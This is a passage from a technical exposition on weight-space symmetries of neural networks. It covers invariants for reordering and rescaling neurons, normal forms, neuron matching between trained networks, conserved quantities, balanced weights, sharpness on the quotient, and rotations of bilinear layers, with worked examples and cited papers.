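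None of this carries over directly to rescaling, because rescaling does not preserve lengths. The points (1000, 0.001) and (1000, 0.002) have products 1 and 2, so they lie on different hyperbolas, but the points are only 0.001 apart. The same two hyperbolas get even closer farther out. Cahill and colleagues use this action as an example in which the distance between any two orbits is zero. A stability guarantee for rescaled neurons therefore has to use another distance, such as the difference between the products wa.

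## Reordering hidden neurons

The reorderings of a hidden layer form a finite group, so invariant polynomials separate all its orbits. The practical problem is to find invariants that a computer can evaluate. For one hidden layer, this means describing an unordered list of vectors, one per neuron. Each vector contains the neuron's incoming weights, its bias (a constant added to the weighted sum) if it has one, and its outgoing weights. The two-neuron ReLU network from the first section becomes the list (1, 2, 2), (3, −1, 1). Two layers are in the same orbit exactly when their lists contain the same vectors, each the same number of times.

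### Power sums of whole neurons

Suppose first that a single number describes each neuron. For n neurons, the sums of the first through nth powers of these numbers determine the numbers up to order. For example, if two numbers have sum 5 and sum of squares 13, their product is (5² − 13)/2 = 6, so they are the roots of z² − 5z + 6, which are 2 and 3. For longer lists, the power sums likewise give the coefficients of a polynomial whose roots are the numbers.

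If each neuron has several weights, the invariants must combine weights of the same neuron. For neurons (a₁, b₁), …, (aₙ, bₙ), the polarised power sums are

∑ⱼ aⱼᵏ bⱼˡ, with k + l between 1 and n,

and neurons with more weights have more factors in each term. To see that these sums separate all orbits, choose any vector u and replace each neuron xⱼ by the number u·xⱼ. Expanding the sum of the kth powers of these numbers gives a combination of polarised power sums. If two layers x and y have the same polarised power sums, then for every u the numbers u·xⱼ and u·yⱼ agree up to order. The reordering might depend on u, but there are only finitely many reorderings, and each works for a set of vectors u that forms a subspace. Finitely many subspaces can fill the whole space only if one of them is the whole space. One reordering therefore works for every u, and it turns one layer into the other.

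A layer of 20 neurons with 10 weights each has about 30 million polarised power sums. Dym and Gortler's random invariants use the same projection. To compute one, we choose a random u, sort the numbers u·xⱼ, and add them up with random coefficients. The layer has D = 200 weights, so by their 2D + 1 bound 401 of these invariants are enough, and each takes little more work than sorting 20 numbers. Power sums of neuron tensors, instead of raw weights, would also be unaffected by rescaling a bilinear layer.

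### Why statistics of single weights fail

It is tempting to summarise a layer one weight at a time, for example by the mean and variance of all first incoming weights, then of all second incoming weights, and so on. Such statistics are invariant under reordering, but they don't separate orbits. Take two layers with one input and one output, and write each neuron as its incoming weight followed by its outgoing weight:

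| | Neurons | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | (0, 0), (1, 1) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Layer B | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

Every statistic of a single column is the same for both layers, as is each column's sorted list. Yet with ReLU, layer A computes ReLU(x), while layer B always outputs zero because its only neuron that responds to the input has outgoing weight 0. The sum of products separates the two layers because it depends on how incoming and outgoing weights are paired.

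Lopatin and Reimers (2019), in *Separating invariants for multisymmetric polynomials*, worked out how many weights an invariant has to combine. For two neurons with any number of weights, it is enough to know the sum and the sum of squares of each weight, and the sum of products for each pair of weights. None of these can be left out. Pairs are also enough for three neurons, but not for four:

- Layer C: (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2), (2, 1, 2), (2, 2, 1)
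- Layer D: (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 1), (2, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2)

In any two columns of either layer, each of the combinations (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2) occurs exactly once, so no statistic of one or two weights distinguishes the layers. Multiplying each neuron's three weights and adding the products does distinguish them, giving 13 for layer C and 14 for layer D. Lopatin and Reimers prove that for n neurons it is enough to combine n/2 + 1 (rounded down) weights at a time, which is 11 for 20 neurons.

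### Sorting as a normal form

Sorting the neurons in increasing order of a key, such as the bias, avoids these products. If all the keys are different, every ordering of the layer gives the same sorted list, so two layers are equivalent exactly when their sorted lists agree.

This rule fails when two neurons have the same bias but different incoming weights, because either can come first and one orbit then gets two representatives. Lexicographic sorting breaks such ties by comparing the remaining weights in order until two differ. Only identical neurons stay tied, and their order does not matter.

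As with the points in the plane earlier, the sorted list also jumps when two keys cross. Suppose the neurons (0.50, 3) and (0.51, 7) are sorted by bias, the first number in each pair. If a training step raises the first neuron's bias to 0.52, the two neurons trade places, and the second number at each position changes by 4.

*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) proves that no continuous normal form exists for reordering two or more points with two or more coordinates. For example, take two neurons with weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and rotate both around the origin by half a turn, so that they exchange places. Suppose a continuous rule lists (1, 0) first at the start. It must keep that neuron first throughout the rotation, because the two never meet, so it lists (−1, 0) first at the end. But the unordered list is the same at the start and the end,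 so the rule should list (1, 0) first both times. Neurons with a single weight don't have this problem, because two numbers on a line cannot exchange places without meeting.

How much the jumps matter depends on the rule. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) counts the balls of a small fixed radius needed to cover all the normal forms of n points. This number grows exponentially with n for lexicographic sorting, but only polynomially for the quotient itself. Lists whose first coordinates are all equal are the worst case, because tiny changes to those coordinates can then produce any order. A program that learns from sorted weights may therefore need to see many versions of nearly the same layer.

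### Several hidden layers

In a network with two hidden layers, the matrix W between them has one row for each neuron of the second layer and one column for each neuron of the first. Reordering the second layer permutes the rows, and reordering the first permutes the columns. Lexicographic sorting becomes circular because comparing two rows entry by entry requires the order of the columns, but comparing the columns requires the order of the rows.

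Some sort keys, such as a neuron's bias or the length of its incoming weight vector, avoid the circularity because they do not depend on the order of the neighbouring layer. Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, sort every hidden layer by bias and apply each reordering to the matrices on both sides of the layer. As long as no two neurons in the same layer have equal biases, this gives a normal form for the whole network that varies continuously with its parameters.

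Ties are rare at full precision but common after rounding. Dayan and colleagues checked 60,000 small networks, each trained to reproduce one image of a handwritten digit, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. At full precision, essentially all of them had distinct biases within each layer. When the biases were rounded to 16 bits, 98% still did, but the share fell to 73% at 12 bits and 0.6% at 8 bits. Ties are likely at 8 bits because the 32 biases in a layer form 496 pairs but can take only 256 values. Allowing a choice among five other keys, all measures of the size of the incoming weights, raised the share at 8 bits to about 80%. At 6 bits or fewer, many networks still had ties under every key.

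### The link to graph isomorphism

When no key works, the problem can be as hard as graph isomorphism, which is deciding whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling their nodes. Any graph can be turned into a network whose first hidden layer has one neuron for each node and whose second has one for each edge. The weight between a node's neuron and an edge's neuron is 1 if the edge touches the node and 0 if it does not. Within each remaining layer, all the weights are equal. Two such networks are in the same orbit exactly when their graphs are isomorphic. A fast test for all deep networks would therefore also be a fast test for graph isomorphism, and no such test was known in 2023.

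Generic weights make the problem easy because they act as labels. If a triangle's edges have weights 1, 2 and 4, the edge weights at its three nodes sum to 3, 5 and 6. Since 3 can only be 1 + 2 and 5 can only be 1 + 4, the edge of weight 1 must join the nodes with sums 3 and 5, and the other edges follow in the same way. Dym and Gortler prove that the sorted node sums and sorted edge weights determine any graph in which different sets of edges always have different total weights. Almost all weighted graphs have this property. If all the edges have weight 1, a node's sum is just the number of its edges.

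Dayan and colleagues give a small example of the hard case. Both of their networks have one input, one output and two hidden layers of four neurons. All biases are 0, all weights outside the middle matrix are 1, and the middle matrices contain only zeros and ones. Each neuron in the second hidden layer has weight 1 from exactly two neurons in the first:

- in the first network, the four pairs are 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1;
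- in the second network, two neurons use the pair 1 and 2, and the other two use the pair 3 and 4.

As graphs, the first matrix is a square and the second is two separate pairs of nodes, with a double edge joining the nodes in each pair. Every row and column of both matrices sums to 2, and both networks compute 8·ReLU(x). But the first matrix has rank 3 and the second has rank 2. Reordering rows and columns does not change the rank, so the networks are in different orbits of the same fibre.

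### Networks that read weights

Researchers can train one network to read the weights of another, for example to predict its accuracy, instead of designing invariants by hand. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from networks that read raw weights to designs that account for reordering. A common design treats the network being read as a graph. The reading network keeps a list of features for each neuron and repeatedly updates it using a sum over the connected neurons. A final sum over all neurons gives the output, and neither sum depends on the order of the neurons.

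Dayan and colleagues compared six prominent designs and proved that five of them can approximate the same functions of the weights. If two networks compute different functions, some reader built on one of these five designs gives them different outputs. If the biases within each layer are distinct, the five designs can approximate every continuous function of the weights that stays the same when neurons are reordered. If some biases are equal, they can fail, as they do on the square and the double edges. Each neuron in those two networks has the same surroundings as every other neuron in its layer, so the sums never differ. The sixth design tells the two networks apart because it compares the rows of a matrix with each other, and only the second matrix has identical rows.

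When the five designs confuse two orbits, both belong to the same fibre, so they compute the same function. This does not hurt predictions of a network's accuracy, which depends only on the function, but it may make it impossible to distinguish two ways of computing that function.

### Matching neurons between trained networks

Two training runs almost never end in the same orbit, so an exact test is little help in measuring how similar the resulting networks are. It is more useful to find the reordering that brings one network closest to the other. For one layer, this is a linear assignment problem. Every neuron in network A is scored for similarity to every neuron in network B, and the goal is to find the pairing with the highest total. Pairing the most similar neurons first can miss it. If A's first neuron scores 0.9 and 0.8 with B's two neurons, and A's second scores 0.8 and 0.1, taking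 the 0.9 first gives a total of 1.0, while the other pairing gives 1.6. Standard algorithms find the best pairing in polynomial time.

The scores can come from the weights or from activations, the values that neurons take on a set of inputs. Erdogan (2025), in *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights*, notes that matching weights takes less computation than matching activations because it does not require running the networks, but it ignores the data. Matching weights is also circular in deep networks, because comparing incoming weights requires a matching of the previous layer. Matching activations avoids this circularity because each layer can be compared on the same inputs. A method by Peña and colleagues replaces the all-or-nothing pairing with a table of numbers adjusted by gradient descent. Some similarity scores do not require pairing neurons.

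A common test of a matching is to average the two networks. Averaging the weights of the ReLU network from the first section with those of its swapped copy gives two identical neurons, each with incoming weights (2, 0.5) and outgoing weight 1.5. At the input (−1, 1), the original and the copy both output 2, but the average outputs 0. Undoing the swap before averaging removes the error. Two networks are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. A rise in the loss along that line is called a barrier.

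Matching is older than this test. In 2015, Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked whether different networks learn the same representations. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues looked for curved paths of low loss between trained networks. In 2022, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering the neurons is enough to make these paths straight, and in 2023, Ainsworth and colleagues published Git Re-Basin, which gives practical matching algorithms. Instead of sorting neurons, one can also match every network to a single reference network. Erdogan uses this as a normal form but notes that it is only approximate, because the matching algorithms do not always find the best reordering.

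### Why a feature lands on a particular neuron

In an ordinary layer, the random starting weights decide which neuron learns which feature, so neuron 5 in one run need not correspond to neuron 5 in another. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) studied what it takes to make the assignment the same in every run. One approach is to remove a different random set of connections from each neuron, using the same sets in every run, so that no reordering is an exact symmetry. Yet the barrier between two runs remained high, and matching the neurons lowered it about as well as in ordinary networks.

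This is because real inputs vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. A neuron that doesn't receive one pixel can often recover its value from correlated pixels, so the neurons remain interchangeable on the data. However, they may need weights of different sizes. Suppose all inputs have the form (a, 0.01a, b, 0.01b), neuron 1 receives only the first and last coordinates, and neuron 2 receives only the middle two. Both can compute b, but neuron 1 needs a weight of 100 and neuron 2 needs a weight of 1. Training tends to favour small weights, so neuron 2 will usually end up computing b.

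Bürgin and colleagues got a stronger effect by fixing some of each neuron's weights at large random values instead of at zero. Simple networks trained on handwritten digits then became linearly connected without any matching, and more complex image networks did so to some degree. The effect again depends on the data. If the inputs vary in only a few directions, the fixed parts of many neurons look almost alike on them, and exchanging two neurons has little effect. With 64 neurons and artificial data, the accuracy halfway between two runs was 46.4 percentage points below that of the trained networks when the data varied in 2 dimensions, 15.7 points below in 8 dimensions, and 6.1 points below in 32. These figures come from only two pairs of networks each, but they follow the pattern predicted by the theory. Large fixed weights also restrict which features the network can learn.

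Matching by activations depends on the data in the same way. In the example with 0.01b, a neuron that reads b directly and one that multiplies the last coordinate by 100 have identical activations on every input of that form, so the matching treats them as the same neuron. But on the input (0, 0, 1, 0), the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

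## Rescaling the weights of a neuron

The rescalings of a neuron form a group that is not compact, so invariant polynomials are not guaranteed to separate all its orbits. They separate the orbits of bilinear neurons that contribute to the output, but not those of neurons that contribute nothing. For ReLU neurons, they can also take the same values on weights that differ in sign and compute different functions.

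### Neuron tensors

The rescalings of a bilinear neuron are

(l, r, d) → (αl, βr, d/(αβ)), with α and β nonzero.

These changes leave the neuron tensor d ⊗ l ⊗ r the same. If l, r and d are all nonzero, the tensor also determines the orbit.

To prove this, suppose that (l, r, d) and (l′, r′, d′) have the same neuron tensor and that l, r and d are nonzero. Choose nonzero entries d_i, l_j and r_k. Their product is an entry of the tensor, so it equals d′_i l′_j r′_k, and these three numbers are nonzero too. With i and k fixed, the tensor entries for varying j form the vector d_i r_k l for the first neuron and d′_i r′_k l′ for the second. These vectors are equal, so l′ = αl for some nonzero α. In the same way, r′ = βr for some nonzero β. The second tensor is therefore αβ·(d′ ⊗ l ⊗ r). Since this equals d ⊗ l ⊗ r, d′ = d/(αβ).

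The proof also shows how to recover the weights. The neuron from the first section has the tensor with rows (6, −2) and (12, −4). The first column is a multiple of (1, 2) and the first row is a multiple of (3, −1), which gives l and r up to scale. If we set the first entries of l and r to 1, we get l = (1, 2), r = (1, −1/3) and d = 6.

If both sides receive the same input, l and r can also be swapped, and the symmetric part of the tensor replaces the tensor. For a single neuron that contributes to the output, the symmetric part still determines the orbit. It fixes the polynomial (l·x)(r·x) up to scale, and because polynomials factor uniquely, this determines l and r up to order and scale.

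### Dead neurons

A bilinear neuron is dead if l, r or d is zero. Its tensor is then zero, so it adds nothing to the output. Infinitely many orbits have a zero tensor. For example, if l = 0, r = (1, t) and d = 1, rescaling multiplies both entries of r by the same number. This never changes their ratio t, so each value of t gives a different orbit. Like the three orbits with wa = 0 earlier, these orbits all approach the origin, so no continuous invariant can separate them.

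Two further pieces of information do separate them: which of the three vectors are zero, and the line through the origin on which each nonzero vector lies. Nothing else about a dead neuron is invariant. If only l is zero, for example, β can give r any length, and α can then give d any length. We can record the line containing v as the matrix vvᵀ/‖v‖², which is the same for every nonzero multiple of v.

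These differences can affect what the network learns next, though they don't affect what it computes. The derivative of d(l·x)(r·x) with respect to any one of the three vectors contains the other two. If only l is zero, the derivative with respect to l is usually nonzero, so further training can revive the neuron. If two of the vectors are zero, every derivative is zero, so gradient descent can't revive it. An analyst who studies a finished network can delete the dead neurons. The unordered list of the remaining neuron tensors then separates the orbits under rescaling and reordering together.

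### The sign that products miss

A ReLU neuron computes a·ReLU(w·x), and the rescaling (w, a) → (cw, a/c) is guaranteed to preserve this function only when c is positive. Tran, Tran-Huu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* that an invertible matrix can be applied before or after a layer of ReLUs with the same result only if it reorders the neurons and multiplies them by positive numbers.

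The invariant polynomials discussed earlier do not separate w = a = 1 from w = a = −1. This matters for ReLU neurons because the first pair of weights gives ReLU(x) and the second gives −ReLU(−x). At x = 2, the outputs are 2 and 0.

Two non-polynomial invariants solve the problem:

u = w/‖w‖ and s = a‖w‖.

Rescaling by a positive factor c changes neither u nor s. Conversely, if (w, a) and (w′, a′) have the same u and s, then w′ = cw, where c = ‖w′‖/‖w‖ is positive, and a′ = a‖w‖/‖w′‖ = a/c, so the two neurons are in the same orbit. For neuron 1 of the ReLU network in the first section, u is about (0.447, 0.894) and s is about 4.47, before and after the rescaling by 10. In the pair that polynomials do not distinguish, one neuron has u = 1 and s = 1, and the other has u = −1 and s = −1.

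The argument requires w to be nonzero but still holds when a is zero, so u and s separate even neurons that are dead because their outgoing weight is zero. If w = 0, the sign of a separates the three remaining orbits. The values u and s also give a normal form, with incoming weights u and outgoing weight s. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* uses this normal form to remove the freedom to rescale.

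Tran and colleagues built a network that reads other networks' weights and is unaffected by positive rescaling. They trained it to predict how accurate small image classifiers are, then rescaled the classifiers' neurons by random factors of up to a million. Its predictions stayed about as good, while those of earlier designs became much worse. But its invariants do not separate orbits, because the design never combines weights from different layers before it removes their scale and so cannot compute a‖w‖. Its formulas give the same values to networks that compute ReLU(x) and 2·ReLU(x) with the same incoming weight. This matters little for predicting accuracy, because doubling all of a classifier's outputs does not change which one is largest.

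### Path products in deep networks

In a deep ReLU network, a weight between two hidden layers is outgoing for one neuron and incoming for another, so two scale factors act on it. Multiplying the weights along a whole path cancels these factors. A path runs from an input to an output through one neuron in each hidden layer. It can also start at a bias, which acts as a weight from a constant input of 1. Each path through a neuron contains one of its incoming weights and one of its outgoing weights, so multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the path's product unchanged.

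The output can also be computed from the path products. For a given input, each hidden neuron is either on or off. The output is the sum, over all paths whose hidden neurons are all on, of the path's product times the input where the path starts. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the paths through neuron 1 have products 2 and 4, and the paths through neuron 2 have products 3 and −1. At (1, 1) both neurons are on, and the output is 2 + 4 + 3 − 1 = 8. At (1, −1) only neuron 2 is on, and the output is 3 + 1 = 4.

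The path products alone do not determine which neurons are on. Consider the network w₃·ReLU(w₂·ReLU(w₁x)), which has a single path. With weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) = (1, 1, 1), it computes ReLU(x). With weights (−1, −1, 1), the path product is still 1, but the output is always zero, because the inner ReLU's output is never negative and multiplying it by w₂ = −1 gives the outer ReLU an input that is never positive.

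Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, prove that two weight settings without dead neurons are in the same rescaling orbit exactly when all their path products agree and each weight has the same sign (positive, negative or zero) in both. A hidden neuron is dead if every path through it has a product of zero.

Positive rescaling preserves both products and signs, which proves one direction. For the other, we divide each nonzero weight of the second setting by the corresponding weight of the first. These ratios are positive, and they multiply to 1 along every path with a nonzero product. For a hidden neuron v, we define c_v as the product of the ratios from the start of such a path up to v. All routes into v give the same c_v, because any two of them can continue along the same route to the output, and the ratios multiply to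 1 along both complete paths. The ratio for a weight from neuron u to neuron v is therefore c_v/c_u, which is exactly the effect of rescaling u by c_u and v by c_v.

The theorem fails for dead neurons. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, the product of the weights along every path through it is also zero. The incoming weight vectors (1, 2) and (1, 3) then have the same signs and path products, but they point in different directions, so they belong to different orbits.

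Listing the products is rarely practical. A network with one input, one output and ten hidden layers of ten neurons has 920 weights, not counting biases, but ten billion paths from input to output. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, put the number of paths in ResNet18, a common image network, at around 10⁵³. Computing a normal form takes much less computation. Starting at the input, we rescale each neuron so that its incoming weights, including the bias, have length 1, and multiply its outgoing weights by the old length before moving to the next layer. If every neuron has at least one nonzero incoming weight or bias, two settings are in the same rescaling orbit exactly when this procedure gives the same result for both.

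None of this shows whether two networks with the same function must have the same path products. In *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023) argue that interpreting a layer's features is more meaningful when the network's function determines its weights up to reordering and positive rescaling of the neurons.

### Conserved quantities

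Gradient flow is an idealised form of training in which the weights move continuously in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a ReLU neuron with one output, it keeps the number ‖w‖² − a² constant. The loss L depends only on the network's function, so L(cw, a/c) is the same for every positive c. Its derivative with respect to c at c = 1 is therefore zero:

w·∇_w L − a·∂L/∂a = 0.

Under gradient flow, w changes at the rate −∇_w L and a at the rate −∂L/∂a. The rate of change of ‖w‖² − a² is therefore −2 times the left-hand side, which is zero, so ‖w‖² − a² is conserved. Zhao and colleagues credit this result to Du and colleagues (2018). For a bilinear neuron, the same argument gives two conserved quantities, ‖l‖² − ‖r‖² and ‖l‖² − ‖d‖², one for each free scale factor.

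The quantity ‖w‖² − a² is conserved, meaning that it is constant in time, but it is not an invariant, because it changes along an orbit. For neuron 1 of the ReLU network, it is 5 − 4 = 1 before the rescaling by 10 and 500 − 0.04 = 499.96 after. If w and a are nonzero, it takes every real value exactly once as c grows from zero to infinity. Its value therefore shows the position within an orbit but does not tell orbits apart. With one input, for example, the weights (1, 1) and (2, 2) both give the value 0, but the neurons compute ReLU(x) and 4·ReLU(x). The invariants u and s are constant along an orbit but change as the network learns.

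A network's position within the orbit affects how fast it learns. Suppose a neuron has one positive incoming weight w and one positive outgoing weight a, so that it computes p·ReLU(x) with p = wa. Under gradient flow, p changes at the rate −(w² + a²)·dL/dp. The factor w² + a² is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and 100.01 for (10, 0.1), so the same function changes about 50 times as fast from the second starting point. Lebeurrier and colleagues use this effect by choosing a good rescaling before training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their method matched the accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 times fewer passes through the data.

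Real training takes finite steps, which do not conserve ‖w‖² − a² exactly. With the same two weights, a step of size η multiplies w² − a² by 1 − η²g², where g = dL/dp. For example, if w = 2, a = 1, g = 1 and η = 0.1, the weights become 1.9 and 0.8, and the difference falls from 3 to 2.97. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which such differences shrank exponentially when the learning rate was large, and a proof that the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of data, has a similar effect. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training, also makes the difference decay exponentially. A small difference in a trained network may therefore reflect the training settings more than what the network has learned.

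### Balanced weights

A ReLU neuron is balanced when its incoming and outgoing weights have the same length, ‖w‖² = a². The balanced point has the smallest norm on the orbit. Rescaling by c gives the squared norm c²‖w‖² + a²/c², and the product of these two terms does not depend on c, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. For neuron 1, the squared norm is 9 in the original network, 500.04 after rescaling by 10, and 8.94 at the balanced point, where both lengths are about 2.11.

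Each orbit with w and a nonzero contains exactly one balanced point, so balancing is another normal form. For a bilinear neuron, the norm is smallest when l, r and d all have the same length, about 2.42 in the earlier example. There are four such points, because α and β can each be 1 or −1 without changing any length.

The Kempf–Ness theorem, which George Kempf and Linda Ness proved in 1979, extends this picture to every reductive group that acts linearly. It requires a norm that the group's compact part preserves. For the bilinear neuron with real weights, the compact part consists of the sign flips. An orbit has a point of smallest norm exactly when the orbit is closed. If no small change from the group alters the norm at a point to first order, that point has the smallest norm on its orbit. The compact part can turn any point of smallest norm on an orbit into any other such point on that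 orbit. Kempf and Ness worked with complex numbers, and *Invariant theory and scaling algorithms for maximum likelihood estimation* (2020) states a version that also covers real ones.

For rescaling, this follows from convexity. With c = eˢ, the squared norm of a ReLU neuron is ‖w‖²e²ˢ + a²e⁻²ˢ. This is a convex function of s, so any point where its slope is zero is its minimum. If a = 0 and w is nonzero, the norm approaches zero as s decreases but never reaches it, so this dead neuron has no balanced form and its orbit is not closed. *Toric invariant theory for maximum likelihood estimation in log-linear models* (2020) points to an elementary proof for general groups of rescalings.

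At s = 0, the slope of the squared norm is 2(‖w‖² − a²), twice the conserved quantity. Lindsey and Menon (2025), in *Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network*, use this connection to explain the conservation laws of networks without activations, whose function is a product of matrices. Each pair of neighbouring layers in such a network has a conserved matrix, W_kW_kᵀ − W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1}, and the network is balanced when all these matrices are zero. Lindsey and Menon prove that if the layers are square and their product has full rank, the balanced weights are exactly those with the smallest norm among weights that compute the same function. They also study a flow that lowers the norm as fast as possible without changing the function. After time t, the flow has multiplied every conserved matrix by e⁻²ᵗ.

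Lindsey and Menon regard this as a form of Occam's razor, in which the weights with the smallest norm give the simplest description of a function. But for ReLU neurons, the selected point depends on how we measure size. For neuron 1, c ≈ 0.95 minimises the sum of squares, while c ≈ 0.82 minimises the sum of absolute values. Balancing is a convenient way to choose one point from each orbit, but other choices separate the orbits equally well.

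### Sharpness of the loss

Sharpness describes how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from a minimum. Many researchers think networks at flat minima do better on new data. A common measure is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight.

Rescaling can change this number a lot. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) shows that, for networks that fit their training data exactly under squared loss, the trace is the average squared length of the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. For the neuron a·ReLU(wx) and a single data point with input 1 and target 1, the gradient is (a, w), so the trace is w² + a². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, but the trace is 2 for the first and 100.01 for the second.

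*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) states that changes that preserve the function can make the trace arbitrarily large or small. In this example they can make it arbitrarily large but not arbitrarily small, because wa = 1 and so w² + a² is at least 2. The smallest trace on the orbit is an invariant.

Here the balanced weights also have the smallest trace. Lebeurrier and colleagues show that this and several other criteria for choosing a rescaling agree on toy examples but not on larger models. Balance and smallest trace can disagree even for a neuron with two inputs. Let w = (1, 0) and a = 1, and let the only data point be (1, 1) with target 1. These weights are balanced and have trace 3, but multiplying w by about 1.19 and dividing a by the same number lowers the trace to 2.83.

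Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, instead defines sharpness as the trace of the Hessian of the loss on the quotient, where each point is an orbit. Rescaling keeps the weights in the same orbit, so it does not change the sharpness. Miyagawa proves that if a small deviation from an exact fit does not grow on average during one step of SGD, the sharpness is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η is the learning rate. Another theorem uses the sharpness to bound how sensitive the output is to small changes in the training inputs.

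Miyagawa checked the first bound on a small ReLU network with 27 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The stability condition held for 11 of them, and all 11 met the bound, as the theorem requires. But the theorem applies to steps taken on the quotient, whereas ordinary SGD updates the weights themselves, and the effect of its steps depends on the weights' scale. The theorem therefore does not by itself explain why ordinary training would find flat minima.

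Defining sharpness on the quotient also requires a metric, a rule for measuring the length of small steps between orbits, and Miyagawa's definition leaves this choice open. For the neuron p·ReLU(x) with an exact fit at x = 1, three reasonable metrics give different answers:

| How to measure a small step | Sharpness at p = 1 | Sharpness at p = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in p | 1 | 1 |
| Percentage change in p | 1 | 16 |
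| Distance between balanced weights | 2 | 8 |

None of these numbers changes under rescaling, yet they disagree about whether 4·ReLU(x) is sharper than ReLU(x), and by how much.

One possible metric measures a step by how much it changes the network's outputs on the training data. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* uses this metric. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* uses the Fisher metric, which similarly measures changes in the predicted probabilities. Under squared loss, the metric based on outputs equals the Hessian at an exact fit, so the trace only counts the dimensions of the quotient and cannot rank two exact fits with quotients of the same dimension. This is why the first row of the table, which uses this metric, contains only ones.

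## Rotating the hidden or input space of a bilinear layer

Unlike reordering or rescaling, rotating the hidden space mixes neurons. Most bilinear layers don't allow this without a change in their function, but some layers with a single output do, and an attention head allows any invertible map of its internal space. Rotating the input space changes the layer's function, but anyone comparing two networks with different internal bases has to disregard such rotations.

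### When the hidden space can rotate

A bilinear layer multiplies the vectors u = Lx and v = Rx entry by entry. Suppose we replace them with Au and Bv, where A and B are invertible, and look for a matrix C that restores the old products:

C((Au) ⊙ (Bv)) = u ⊙ v for all u and v.

Bürgisser and Ikenmeyer (2010), in *Geometric Complexity Theory and Tensor Rank*, list all the solutions. A and B must reorder the entries in the same way and multiply each by a nonzero factor, and C must undo the reordering and scaling.

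The product of the ith and jth coordinate vectors is zero when i and j are different. Since C is invertible, column i of A and column j of B cannot both have a nonzero entry in the same row. With m hidden neurons, the m − 1 columns of B other than column i are linearly independent, so together they have nonzero entries in at least m − 1 rows. Column i of A can therefore have a nonzero entry in only one row. Exchanging A and B gives the same result for the columns of B.

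If a bilinear layer outputs x₁² and x₂², rotating its hidden space by 45 degrees gives the products ½(x₁ + x₂)² and ½(x₁ − x₂)². At the input (3, 1), these products are 8 and 2, while the original outputs are 9 and 1. No outgoing weights can recover x₁² from the new products, because every linear combination of them has equal coefficients on x₁² and x₂².

This rules out a rotation that works for all weights. A generic layer with several outputs and few enough neurons allows no rotation. In a very wide layer, new outgoing weights can often make up for a rotation, but those weights depend on the layer's other weights, so they don't come from a fixed group of changes.

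In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied a similar question for activations that work entry by entry. They asked which invertible matrices applied before the activation can be undone by an invertible matrix applied after it. Without an activation, every invertible matrix qualifies. With z², only matrices that reorder the entries and multiply each by a nonzero factor do. They also tested ReLU experimentally by applying a random transformation to one layer of a small image network, freezing the network up to that layer and retraining the rest. Accuracy fell much less after a reordering with positive rescaling than after a rotation.

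The same paper reports that in a standard image network with ReLUs, single neurons matched human concepts more often than directions in a rotated basis did. In two networks with no activation function at the point of measurement, rotating the basis did not lower the share of interpretable directions. These results support studying single neurons when the architecture fixes the basis, but not when the basis can be rotated freely.

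### One output and the Gram matrix

A single output doesn't have to preserve each product, only their sum. Consider a layer that adds the squares of its hidden values:

f(x) = ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx.

If a bilinear layer has L = R = W and all outgoing weights equal to 1, its output for an input x is the squared length of Wx. Replacing W with QW, where Q is any rotation or reflection, leaves the function unchanged because Q preserves lengths.

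The Gram matrix WᵀW contains the inner products of the columns of W. Replacing W with QW, where Q is a rotation or reflection, doesn't change it, because QᵀQ is the identity. The Gram matrix also separates the orbits, meaning that if another matrix V of the same size has VᵀV = WᵀW, then V = QW for some such Q. The equal Gram matrices give ‖Wx‖ = ‖Vx‖ for every x, so we can define a map that sends each Wx to Vx. If Wx = Wy, then V(x − y) has length zero, so Vx = Vy and the map is well defined. It is linear and preserves lengths. We can extend it to a rotation or reflection Q of the whole hidden space by matching orthonormal bases of the remaining directions on each side. *Unitary and orthogonal equivalence of sets of matrices* (Jing, 2015) proves the same fact using singular values.

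Among layers of this form, the orbit is also the whole fibre. The outputs determine the Gram matrix, because f at the ith coordinate vector equals the ith diagonal entry, and f at the sum of two coordinate vectors then gives the off-diagonal entry. Two such layers with the same number of neurons therefore compute the same function exactly when a rotation or reflection turns one into the other.

Compare these two ways of computing one function:

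x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)².

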